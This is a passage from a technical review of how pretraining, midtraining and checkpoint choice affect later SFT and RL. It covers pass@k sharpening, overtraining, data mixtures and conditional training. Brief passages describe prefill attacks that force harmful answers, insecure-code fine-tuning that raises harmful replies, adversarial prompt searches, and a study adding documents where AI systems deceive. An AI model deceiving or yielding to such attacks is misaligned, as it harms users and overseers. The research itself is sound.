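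Lucky guesses can inflate the score. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time, so researchers read some of the successful responses to check the reasoning. The prompt also affects the score, because a base model may be able to solve a problem but fail to present the answer in the required format.

Responses to the tenant's request can't be checked automatically. A developer could ask labellers to mark 64 sampled summaries as acceptable or not, or could take the highest reward-model score among k samples. But nearly all the research on readiness uses tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics, and it is uncertain how far its results carry over to RLHF.

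### Does RL only sharpen the base model?

Researchers disagree about whether RL adds abilities or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They call it sharpening when RL raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large k unchanged or lower, and expansion when RL raises both.

The best-known case for sharpening comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7B to 32B parameters with versions trained using RL with verifiable rewards and no SFT. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts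 per problem.

The same thing happened during a single training run. As Yue and colleagues trained a 7B model, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the RL model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

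Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base models' success. Of the hardest grade-school problems that a base model solved, with accuracy below 5%, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer backed by sound reasoning. Programming tests, which are hard to pass by luck, showed the same pattern. In contrast, a 7B model trained on a much stronger model's written solutions clearly beat its base model at every k.

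Two later results support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5B mathematics model, decoding greedily, answered correctly only after RL. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 samples. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL on a 14B model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a 30-problem benchmark, that drop would be a single problem, from 20 solved to 19.

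Ideal reweighting by reward would not lower pass@k at large k. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy has a higher success rate on every problem that the base model solves sometimes but not always, so pass@k should rise or stay level for every k. The drop must therefore come from how training proceeds. One likely cause is that an update favouring the solutions sampled for one problem also changes the model's behaviour on other problems, where a rare correct solution may disappear before training samples it.

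Yue and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that RL models only need more randomness when they generate text. Raising the sampling temperature until the RL model's output was as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the lost performance. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

The clearest evidence for expansion on a realistic task comes from *KARL* (2026), which describes RL for agents that answer questions from documents over many steps. After three rounds of RL, the model's best score in two attempts was higher than the best score its base model, GLM 4.5 Air, reached in 16. This shows more than a small gain in reliability, but the comparison stops at 16 attempts, and some crossovers in mathematics appeared only after hundreds.

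### RL on unfinished base models

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked whether sharpening comes from RL itself or from the SFT that usually precedes it. They pretrained a 1B model on 50B tokens, about 20% of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints. They fine-tuned each checkpoint with RL alone, with SFT alone, and with SFT followed by RL.

Each training problem had about 23 worked solutions. SFT normally used one of these, chosen at random. RL used only the final answer, and was run with GRPO, 32 sampled responses per problem and a small extra reward for the right format. The researchers ran every method until it stopped improving, then tested the models on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). They gave the fine-tuned models no worked examples in the prompt, but gave the base checkpoints eight because those models could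 not reliably follow instructions.

RL worked even on very early pretraining checkpoints. After 4B tokens of pretraining, about a fifth of the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems on its first attempt (pass@1). RL raised this to about 18%. By 10B tokens, RL alone beat SFT alone on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by RL, even though it used no worked solutions.

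At checkpoints between 4B and 10B tokens, some random seeds failed to improve, and the 18% comes from a successful one. In an example at 4B tokens, a failing run had almost the same training reward as a successful run. The failure showed only in the reward on separate validation problems, which stalled at the level achievable through correct formatting alone.

RL alone did less well on the harder MATH problems, where it stayed behind SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. Scaling the model to 4B parameters raised its scores before and after RL but did not increase the gain from RL. Adding 10B tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the 1B model's pretraining increased the gain and brought RL alone level with SFT alone. In a separate GSM8K experiment, sampling 5 or 64 responses per problem led to similar final scores, even when the model trained only on problems it had rarely solved.

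On GSM8K, Bansal and colleagues found both sharpening and expansion from the same base checkpoint. SFT raised pass@1 and pass@32, and RL after that raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32 (sharpening). RL applied directly to the checkpoint raised both (expansion). The researchers suggest that after SFT the model has already seen solutions to the training questions, so RL refines those solutions, whereas without SFT the model has to explore.

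That cannot be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models in the study by Yue and colleagues also went straight from pretraining to RL and still fell behind their base models at large k. The results may also differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and because their small, briefly trained model had much more left to learn about grade-school mathematics than a finished 32B model. Demonstrations can also broaden the range of problems a model can solve. SFT on all 23 solutions to each problem beat both RL alone and SFT followed by RL on pass@8 and pass@32.

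The researchers also tested each method's effect on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics. SFT lowered scores by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, whether it used one solution per problem or all of them, while RL left scores essentially unchanged. The gap may be partly due to the learning rate, which was forty times higher for SFT than for RL. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) found that 1B models forget more at higher SFT learning rates, even when they reach the same training loss.

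Finally, Bansal and colleagues combined the two methods. At each step, they calculated two updates from the same starting parameters, one using a batch of sampled responses and their rewards, and the other using a batch of demonstrations. They then applied the average of the two updates to the model. Each method had its own optimiser with separate running statistics, so the size of one method's gradients did not distort the other's steps.

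The averaged updates gave the best pass@32 at every checkpoint among the methods that used one solution per problem. They also preserved the other abilities about as well as RL alone, while every method with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 points. However, their pass@1 was lower than that of either RL alone or SFT alone. Averaging is therefore more useful to a developer who can check many answers or plans further training than to a tenant who will read only one summary.

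These results may not hold for much larger models or for corpora with less mathematics. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which used chess as its test case, found that RL brought only limited gains when it started from weakly pretrained checkpoints. It raised pass@1 without consistently raising pass@16.

### The edge of competence

How much room a model has to improve may explain why RL expands some models and sharpens others. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by controlling everything a model saw in pretraining. They trained 100M-parameter models on 10B tokens of synthetic word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then ran RL on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right,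 which makes lucky guesses very unlikely.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems was used for RL. The base model could already solve nearly all of these within 128 attempts. It could also solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the range it was trained on. RL on these harder problems improved pass@128 by up to 42%, both on problems in the same range and on those with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were too far beyond the model's abilities.

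A second experiment varied how often a particular setting for word problems appeared in the pretraining data. The same calculation might be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Any pretraining problems in that particular setting were very simple, with two operations each. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to the rare setting. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

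Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model fails at pass@1 but solves at pass@k, and retesting as the model improves. For a group of 16 responses, that means problems with a success rate of at least a few per cent. At a 5% success rate, a group contains at least one success 56% of the time.

The experiment shows that sharpening and expansion can both occur in one model, depending on the problems. This fits the results on real models, where finished models have been trained on a lot of mathematics and have little room to improve at large k, while an early checkpoint has plenty. But an experiment on a 100M-parameter model trained only on arithmetic puzzles can't show where the edge of competence lies in a general model.

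### When the skills are there but the solution is not

A developer can't tell from a pass@k of zero what a base model is missing. The model might correctly give the day, the hours and the instruction in the landlord's letter when asked for each separately, but never combine them in a sentence. Or it might not understand the letter at all. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes two measurements to distinguish these cases.

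Two measures test whether a base model is ready. The first is full-solution support, or whether the model can produce a complete correct solution at all. Pass@k estimates it, using the largest k that the compute budget allows. The second is primitive coverage, which tests each necessary step separately by giving the model the correct work up to that point. Coverage is the success rate on the weakest step, because failing one step can ruin the whole solution.

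A model that scores high on both the individual steps and complete solutions is ready for RL, which can make its successes more frequent. If it performs the steps but never completes a solution, it probably needs practice combining them. If it can't perform the steps, it first needs to learn them from demonstrations or further pretraining. If it completes solutions but fails the steps, the developer should suspect the test, since the model may be using another method or a shortcut.

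Qu tried this on three models of 1B to 1.7B parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. The test problems combined the operations in sequences of two to four steps.

After training on the operations separately, all three models performed each one almost perfectly, but none solved any combined test problem in 64 attempts. Some versions then trained on 100 or 300 combined examples, and every version went through the same GRPO training. The table gives pass@64 on the combined problems before and after RL, averaged over three RL runs.

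| Model | Separate operations only | With 100 combined examples | With 300 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 18% → 48% | 89% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 50% | 63% → 99% | 99% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 7% → 32% | 53% → 97% |

The two Qwen models had learned the steps but never improved without combined examples. Gemma improved, although its pass@64 on the 150 test problems had also been zero. Qu found that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these few successes were enough to start the learning. Developers should therefore measure pass@k on the prompts that RL will use, with the same sampling settings.

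Other versions of the models learned only the first operation separately. Giving them 100 combined examples had no effect, before or after RL. With 300, they solved 2% to 9% of the test problems within 64 attempts, and RL then raised pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. Learning the second operation beforehand evidently made the combined examples more effective.

These models still failed nearly every separate test of the second operation, even though they used it correctly inside complete solutions. Low coverage can therefore mean that the test is unlike the situations in which the model learned the skill. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that coverage predicts the outcome of RL better than pass@k alone does. The separate steps are also much harder to identify in mathematics or summarisation.

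### How well the tests predict

A base model with a high pass@k usually has a high pass@k after RL. Bansal and colleagues found this across their checkpoints on GSM8K and MATH, and suggest measuring pass@k to decide whether RL is worth trying, since it takes little compute. In the chess study, pretraining loss also predicted how well a model played after RL, which fits the view that loss is a reasonable guide when the kind of data stays the same.

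A model's accuracy after SFT can be a poor guide to how much it will gain from RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeating the same demonstrations for more epochs improves a model's scores after SFT while its loss on held-out examples rises sharply. That loss correlated strongly with how much the model later gained from RL. Pass@k at large k was another good predictor, and developers can use both measures to choose between SFT checkpoints without running RL on each.

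Nobody can yet predict well which individual problems RL will fix. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared the gain on each problem with signals measured on the base model before RL. The best signal had a correlation of 0.36 with the gains for one base model and 0.17 for another. An existing checkpoint, fine-tuned from the same base model in a different family of runs, predicted the gains better. When each measurement used separate samples, its correlations were 0.37 and 0.28, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 for the best base-model signal. A developer working with a popular open model can therefore learn more by also testing an existing fine-tuned version.

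### Overtraining

A developer who has saved checkpoints must also decide which one to fine-tune. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the last checkpoint can be a worse choice than an earlier one, even though it normally predicts text best.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model, on an instruction dataset and chose the learning rate that gave the best result on instruction following. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. It also scored about 2% lower on general benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, about the same as a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. They call this drop in fine-tuned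 performance after longer pretraining catastrophic overtraining.

Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters. They tested this by adding random noise to the parameters of models ranging from 15M to 90M parameters, and the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. At first, the improvement from further pretraining outweighed the extra damage, but past a certain point the loss after adding noise began to rise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern.

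A simple theory of two-layer linear models shows how this can happen. During pretraining, the model learns features one by one, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but noise then disturbs that feature too, which adds back $2d\gamma^2\sigma$, where $d$ is the width of the model and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. Learning the feature therefore lowers the loss overall only if $\sigma > 2d\gamma^2$. If that threshold is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds back 1, whereas learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers it by 0.09 and adds back 0.15.

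A lower fine-tuning learning rate reduces the damage, just as less noise would, but may leave the model worse at the new task. The researchers saw no overtraining in 7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is weak evidence that larger models avoid the problem, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a 7B model, while the 1B model had been trained on about 2,500 per parameter when it began to degrade. The researchers did not test RL.

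The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints had both seen more text and reached a lower learning rate. Rofin and colleagues argue that the falling learning rate is largely why further training harms later checkpoints more. In a valley of the loss with curvature $s$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta s$, so the model can settle there only if $s < 2/\eta$. As the learning rate falls, the model can settle in sharper valleys, where a later step of any given size raises the loss more.

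In 3B and 8B models whose developers held the learning rate constant before lowering it, estimated sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell, then rose sharply. In the 3B model, forgetting after SFT jumped then too. Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest fine-tuning learning rate that still gives good results on the new task, but say their evidence doesn't prove that the falling rate causes the sharpness. The falling rate also can't easily explain the noise experiment, in which the learning rate fell to zero for every model and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens.

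Long pretraining can still be worthwhile despite overtraining. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that models pretrained beyond the usual compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter still performed better after fine-tuning than models pretrained at that ratio, as measured with repeated sampling. The best amount of extra pretraining was somewhat smaller than for base models. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), chat models made from late checkpoints performed about as well as one made from the final checkpoint, winning about half of their comparisons with it.

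The damage from overtraining also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) returned to OLMo-1B and moved gradually from the pretraining loss to the SFT loss instead of switching at once. This reduced the damage, and on one of the two instruction datasets the final checkpoint gave the best result.

### Choosing between neighbouring checkpoints

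Checkpoints with almost the same loss and benchmark scores can behave differently. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow a superficial pattern or work out the answer. In one test, the prompt lists sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, then gives a sum whose answer breaks the pattern. The 32B Olmo 3 model got 81% of these final sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

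These swings are not ordinary noise between training steps. One more step barely changed the model's answers, even at a high learning rate, and averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and superficial methods compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which one the model uses.

The swings also affected fine-tuning. When the researchers trained different checkpoints on the same insecure code, some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, and others became slightly less likely to.

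To see whether their tests could guide the choice of checkpoint, the researchers picked an Olmo 3 checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on them and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After SFT on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one 29.8%. After general SFT with some safety examples, the researchers tried to force harmful answers by writing the first words of the model's response. The earlier checkpoint was robust to this in 53% of cases and the later one in 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better on both measures than the final checkpoints from pretraining and midtraining, which were stronger on tasks like those in the fine-tuning data.

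The comparison involved only a few checkpoints from one family of models, and the researchers chose the main pair because the two checkpoints differed so much on the tests. On the 198-question version of GPQA that many developers use, a gap of 6.5 points is about 13 questions. A checkpoint's score on one test was often a poor predictor of its score on another. Even for two datasets of film reviews, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43. The tests take little enough compute to be useful for narrowing down the candidates, but a developer would still need to fine-tune several of them and compare the results on tasks outside the fine-tuning data.

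## Changing the training data before fine-tuning begins

If no available checkpoint is a good starting point, a developer can train one further before fine-tuning. The usual method is midtraining on a mixture of general text and specialised data, such as code or worked mathematics. A developer can also put human preferences into the pretraining text, so the base model already tends towards the behaviour that fine-tuning will reward.

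### Midtraining as a bridge

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) argue that midtraining works by splitting one large distribution shift into two smaller ones. They pretrained models of 70M to 1B parameters on the web corpus C4 for 128B tokens. Partway through, they began mixing in one of five kinds of specialised data, which then made up 5% to 20% of the tokens. A control model trained only on C4 for the same total number of tokens, so any difference comes from the kind of data, not the amount.

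The five kinds were code, mathematics, instructions with responses, general-knowledge questions, and web text that had passed a stricter quality filter. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on one of four small datasets: 5,000 samples of Python code, 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems, 13,679 science questions, or the 1,000 LIMA examples. They measured the loss on held-out examples of the new task and on held-out C4 text to detect forgetting.

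To predict which mixtures would help, they compared how often each token occurs in two datasets:

$$\text{prox}(A,B) = 0.4\,S_{\cos} + 0.3\,S_{\text{Jac}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{JS}}$$

Here $S_{\cos}$ is the cosine similarity of the two datasets' token frequencies, and $S_{\text{Jac}}$ is the share of their combined vocabulary that both use. $S_{\text{JS}}$ is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence. The proximity advantage of a midtraining mixture $M$ for a fine-tuning dataset $T$ is $\text{prox}(M,T)-\text{prox}(\text{C4},T)$. If C4 scores 0.50 against the Python data and a mixture of code and C4 scores 0.65, the mixture's advantage is 0.15.

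This advantage had a correlation of 0.87 with the improvement after fine-tuning in the 70M models, and a weaker one in larger models. The measure takes little compute, but it ignores word order, so a working program and the same program with its tokens shuffled get identical scores.

### Why a better starting point can limit forgetting

The researchers also derived a bound on forgetting. Let $J_P$ be the loss on pretraining text and $J_T$ the loss on the fine-tuning data. A step of fine-tuning with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla J_T$. If $L_P$ limits how quickly the gradient of $J_P$ can change, then one step raises the pretraining loss by at most

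$$-\eta\,\nabla J_P\cdot\nabla J_T + \frac{L_P\eta^2}{2}\,\|\nabla J_T\|^2$$

The dot product is positive when the same change of parameters improves both losses, and negative when the two conflict. The squared term is a cost of curvature, which the model pays even when the gradients are unrelated. But the same step also lowers the fine-tuning loss by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla J_T\|^2$, provided that the learning rate is small enough. The curvature cost of a step is therefore at most $L_P\eta$ times the progress that the step makes. Adding up $K$ steps gives

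$$J_P(\theta_K)-J_P(\theta_0) \le -\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\nabla J_P(\theta_k)\cdot\nabla J_T(\theta_k) + L_P\,\eta\,\big(J_T(\theta_0)-J_T^\star\big)$$

where $J_T^\star$ is the lowest possible fine-tuning loss. The sum measures gradient conflict, and the last term measures the work that remains when fine-tuning begins. If midtraining on code brings the initial code loss from 1.2 above the minimum to 0.6 above it, the last term halves.

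This is only an upper bound, so a smaller value lowers the maximum possible forgetting but doesn't guarantee that the model forgets less. The bound assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used the AdamW optimiser, and the researchers do not claim that its smoothness assumptions hold throughout a real model. They also did not measure the gradient conflict. Two results give some direct evidence about how much fine-tuning has left to do. A 410M model midtrained on code began fine-tuning on Python with a lower loss than the control, and in a 70M model, fine-tuning changed the final layer's representations less after midtraining.

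### What the mixtures did

The table gives the 1B models' losses after fine-tuning on Python code or on mathematics. Lower is better throughout.

| Added in midtraining | Code task | Web text, after code task | Maths task | Web text, after maths task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (C4 only) | 2.174 | 3.075 | 0.942 | 3.134 |
| Code, 20% | 1.888 | 3.070 | 0.927 | 3.158 |
| Mathematics, 12% | 2.175 | 3.057 | 0.851 | 3.018 |
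| Instructions, 5% | 2.174 | 3.083 | 0.942 | 3.135 |
| General knowledge, 20% | 2.174 | 3.104 | 0.943 | 3.136 |
| Filtered web text, 20% | 2.175 | 3.106 | 0.943 | 3.137 |

Midtraining on code cut the perplexity on held-out Python from 8.8 to 6.6, and no other mixture changed it noticeably. On the science questions and LIMA, none of the five mixtures lowered the loss by more than 0.006. Even the instruction data barely helped on LIMA, although a share above 5% might have helped more. The tenant's request for a summary is closer to LIMA than to Python, since the letter and the summary are both ordinary English.

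The effect on forgetting was less consistent. In the 1B models, mathematics data lowered the loss on web text after mathematics fine-tuning by 0.116, but code data lowered it after code fine-tuning by only 0.005. In the 410M models, code data lowered it much more, from 5.032 to 4.608. The 1B models were fine-tuned on code at less than a quarter of the 410M models' learning rate, which probably left less forgetting for midtraining to prevent.

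These results all measure loss, so they show that a model predicts Python better, but not that the programs it writes are more likely to run.

### Mixing, switching and timing

A developer could also stop using general text and train only on specialised data, which researchers call continued pretraining. Liu and colleagues compared this with mixing the two kinds of data, using 70M and 160M models. For the 160M model, switching to code cut the loss after code fine-tuning from 2.314 to 2.219, while the 20% mixture cut it to 2.134. Switching raised the loss on web text from 5.254 to 5.369, and the mixture lowered it to 5.079.

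The model trained on the mixture did better despite seeing less code. Its mixture began after 12.6B tokens of pretraining, and it had seen about 23B tokens of code by the end, compared with 45B for the model that switched to code after 83B. Because the starting points differed, this comparison can't show whether the general text or the earlier start led to the better result.

Another experiment on the 70M and 160M models varied both the starting point and the share of code. Using 80% code gave the best results on Python with an early start, but did much worse than 10% with a start at 105B tokens. Raising the share did not make up for a late start. Results worsened from 10% code starting at 42B tokens, to 20% at 63B, to 30% at 84B, even though the later starts gave the model more code in total (about 13B tokens instead of 9B).

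The researchers suggest that a model gradually loses plasticity, the ability to adapt to new data. The learning rate may be part of the reason. It fell throughout the run and was only about a tenth of its peak by 105B tokens. A low rate would weaken the effect of late data, but it doesn't obviously explain why a large amount of code was worse for Python than a small amount.

### Midtraining before reinforcement learning

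These experiments used small models and SFT. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested midtraining on seven finished base models of 3B to 24B parameters, followed by RL on problems with checkable answers. The midtraining used about 27B tokens of web text, code, mathematics, science and chat, including long worked solutions. It raised average scores by 15 to 40 points in mathematics and 5 to 12 in programming.

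The table gives each model's average score across mathematics, programming and science, using the data mixtures that led to the best final result.

| Model | Base | After midtraining | After midtraining and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 11.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 |

RL was much less effective without midtraining. Granite 3.3's final scores were about 37 points lower in mathematics and 14 points lower in programming than with midtraining, and most of the base models stayed near zero on a hard mathematics competition throughout RL.

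This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of midtraining, because the researchers used the midtrained Granite model to select the RL problems. For mathematics, they kept the problems that this model solved exactly once in 16 attempts. On a separate set of competition problems, the base Granite model succeeded in 17% of attempts and the midtrained one in 76%. Problems that the midtrained model rarely solves are therefore likely to be far too hard for the base model. A fairer test would select problems separately for each starting model.

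The pipeline also had no SFT stage. The median length of Granite's answers to competition problems grew from 120 to 2,254 tokens after midtraining, which suggests that the model had learned to write out worked solutions, as it might have through SFT. The study does not show whether ordinary SFT on the same solutions would have prepared the models just as well.

Comparing different midtraining mixtures is cleaner. When both midtraining and RL used only mathematics and code, Granite scored 35.5% on graduate-level science questions. Adding science to the RL problems raised the score to 35.7%, whereas adding it to the midtraining data, with RL unchanged, raised the score to 52.9%. This is the result we would expect if the bridging account extends to RL.

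In the Granite model, midtraining changed about 91% of the parameters by more than 1%, while RL changed about 4% by that much. RL changed the base model about as much as it changed the midtrained model, but the results were far worse. The starting point therefore seems to have mattered more than the size of the update.

Midtraining made performance worse on some tasks, though the averages don't show this. Granite lost about 5 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Its score at finding information in 128,000-token inputs fell from 59 to 6 because the midtraining texts were at most about 8,000 tokens long. Averaging its parameters with the base model's and then training briefly on long texts raised this score to 42.

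Timing results from a 3B model appear to conflict with those from the smaller models. Runwal and colleagues applied the same midtraining to three of its checkpoints, and the latest scored highest on the competition problems, with 77% compared with 66% and 62% for the earlier two. They caution that the latest checkpoint may have been stronger to begin with. The two experiments also differed in design, because Liu and colleagues varied when specialised data entered a pretraining run of fixed length, while Runwal and colleagues added a separate stage to checkpoints of different ages.

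Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ReMiT*, compared the probabilities that a model gave to the same text before midtraining, after midtraining, and after RL. Midtraining had already moved the model much of the way towards the RL version. The gap between the model before midtraining and the RL version was concentrated in a few tokens, often words that direct an argument, such as "Therefore".

Huang and colleagues used this gap to weight the midtraining loss. For each token, they took the RL model's log-probability minus the current model's, subtracted the average of these differences over the text, and called the result $\hat{L}_\Delta$. The token's weight is

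$$w_t = \text{clip}\big(2\sigma(\hat{L}_\Delta),\;1-\epsilon,\;1+\epsilon\big)$$

where $\text{clip}$ keeps the weight between the two limits. A token with an average gap gets a weight of 1, as in ordinary training. If its gap is 0.5 above average, it gets about 1.24, unless the limit is lower. For the 1B OLMo model, this raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks by 5.2% over ordinary midtraining. Across the models tested, the average gain was 3%, and more than 2% remained after fine-tuning. The method requires an RL model from an earlier round of training, so it suits developers who are building the next version of an existing model.

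### Midtraining for software agents

Researchers have tested midtraining on recent, larger models used as software agents. An agent that repairs a program works through a long series of commands, file edits and test results, but pretraining corpora contain almost no records of such work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a midtraining stage for two NVIDIA models: Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which uses 3B of its 30B parameters for each token, and Nemotron 3.5 Super, which uses 12B of its 120B.

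About 65% of their data came from ordinary software development, such as whole code repositories, proposed changes and the discussion around them. Another 10% was records of agents at work, and 20% was text from pretraining. The texts could be up to about 256,000 tokens long.

The researchers ran the same SFT on each model with and without midtraining. For the 30B model, 500B tokens of midtraining raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real programs, from 60.7% to 64.5%. On a version covering more programming languages, the share rose from 55.8% to 62.8%. For the 120B model, 280B tokens raised the score on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, from 11.7% to 15.7%, but lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro from 53.9% to 51.8%. Each comparison is a single run, and the researchers warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

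The agent records mattered most. In an earlier 100B-token experiment on the 30B model, midtraining without them raised the SWE-bench Verified score after SFT from 59.7% to 60.5%, while the full mixture raised it to 63.5%. The most useful data were the most similar to the fine-tuning data, as the bridging account predicts. This similarity also makes midtraining harder to distinguish from a longer SFT stage. The team did not test using the same number of tokens for longer pretraining or SFT, so the extra stage helped but may not have been the best use of the compute.

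Too high a learning rate damaged general abilities even when the mixture included pretraining text. After 100B tokens at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the 30B model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 79.7% to 61.7%. At $1\times10^{-5}$, it fell only to 78.8%, but in early runs that rate had led to smaller gains on agent tasks after SFT. Doubling the share of pretraining text to 40% had no clear benefit.

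Midtraining improved the base model's predictions of unseen code and its ability to reconstruct a file from its edit history, but these measures did not reliably predict which recipe would work best after SFT. The team therefore compared recipes by giving each candidate the same short SFT run.

There is little evidence on how midtraining affects RL. Singhal and colleagues ran 20 steps of RL on the 30B model with and without midtraining. The midtrained version began about two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and stayed ahead. They say the results "do not show that midtraining increases what RL can add", only that its advantage survived the start of RL. It is unclear how much midtraining improves RL itself rather than giving RL a better starting model, both because of this limitation and because of the choice of problems in PRISM.

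### Tagging pretraining text with preferences

The midtraining experiments so far mostly aimed at models' abilities. Developers can also use the training data to influence which abilities a model uses. One early method scores the pretraining text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared several such methods in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* and favoured conditional training.

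Conditional training starts with an automatic scorer, such as a classifier for offensive language, which rates every sentence in the corpus. The developer puts a marker meaning "good" before each sentence that scores above a threshold, and a marker meaning "bad" before each of the others. The model then learns to predict the tagged text:

$$L_{\text{cond}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(c_i, x_i \mid c_{<i}, x_{<i})\Big]$$

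where $x_i$ is a sentence and $c_i$ its marker. To generate text, the developer begins with the "good" marker.

Suppose that after a certain opening sentence in a landlord's letter, 90% of continuations in the corpus are polite and 10% are insulting. An ordinary model that fits the corpus insults the tenant 10% of the time. A conditional model learns a separate distribution for each marker, so if it fits perfectly and the scorer makes no mistakes, it never produces an insult after the marker "good". Deleting the insulting sentences from the corpus would have the same effect, but the model then couldn't learn anything else from them.

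The researchers trained models of about 124M parameters on 3.3B tokens. Generated text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Deleting the worst-scoring text from the training data also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it harmed general abilities more than any other method. Models switched from ordinary to conditional training for the last 1.6B tokens were more toxic than models trained conditionally from the start, and those switched for only the last 330M were more toxic still.

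The markers create a small distribution shift of their own. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* suggests in an appendix that part of the loss in general ability occurs because ordinary text has no markers and so differs from the training text. Leaving some of the training text unmarked probably helps. Introducing markers after ordinary pretraining also made the model worse for about 100M tokens.

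Conditional training did not make the models safe against deliberate attack. Average toxicity kept rising over ten rounds in which another model searched for prompts that would provoke offensive replies. The method also depends on a scorer that can judge a sentence out of context. Such a scorer is better suited to detecting insults than to judging summaries, where quality depends on whether the sentence includes the relevant details from the source text.

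### Documents about how AI systems behave

A more recent approach adds new documents instead of tagging old ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model learns how an AI assistant should behave from the descriptions of AI in its corpus. If many stories and articles describe AI systems that deceive people, the model may predict that an assistant would do the same.

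Researchers pretrained 6.9B-parameter models on 500B tokens of web text and midtrained them on another 50B. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either well or badly.

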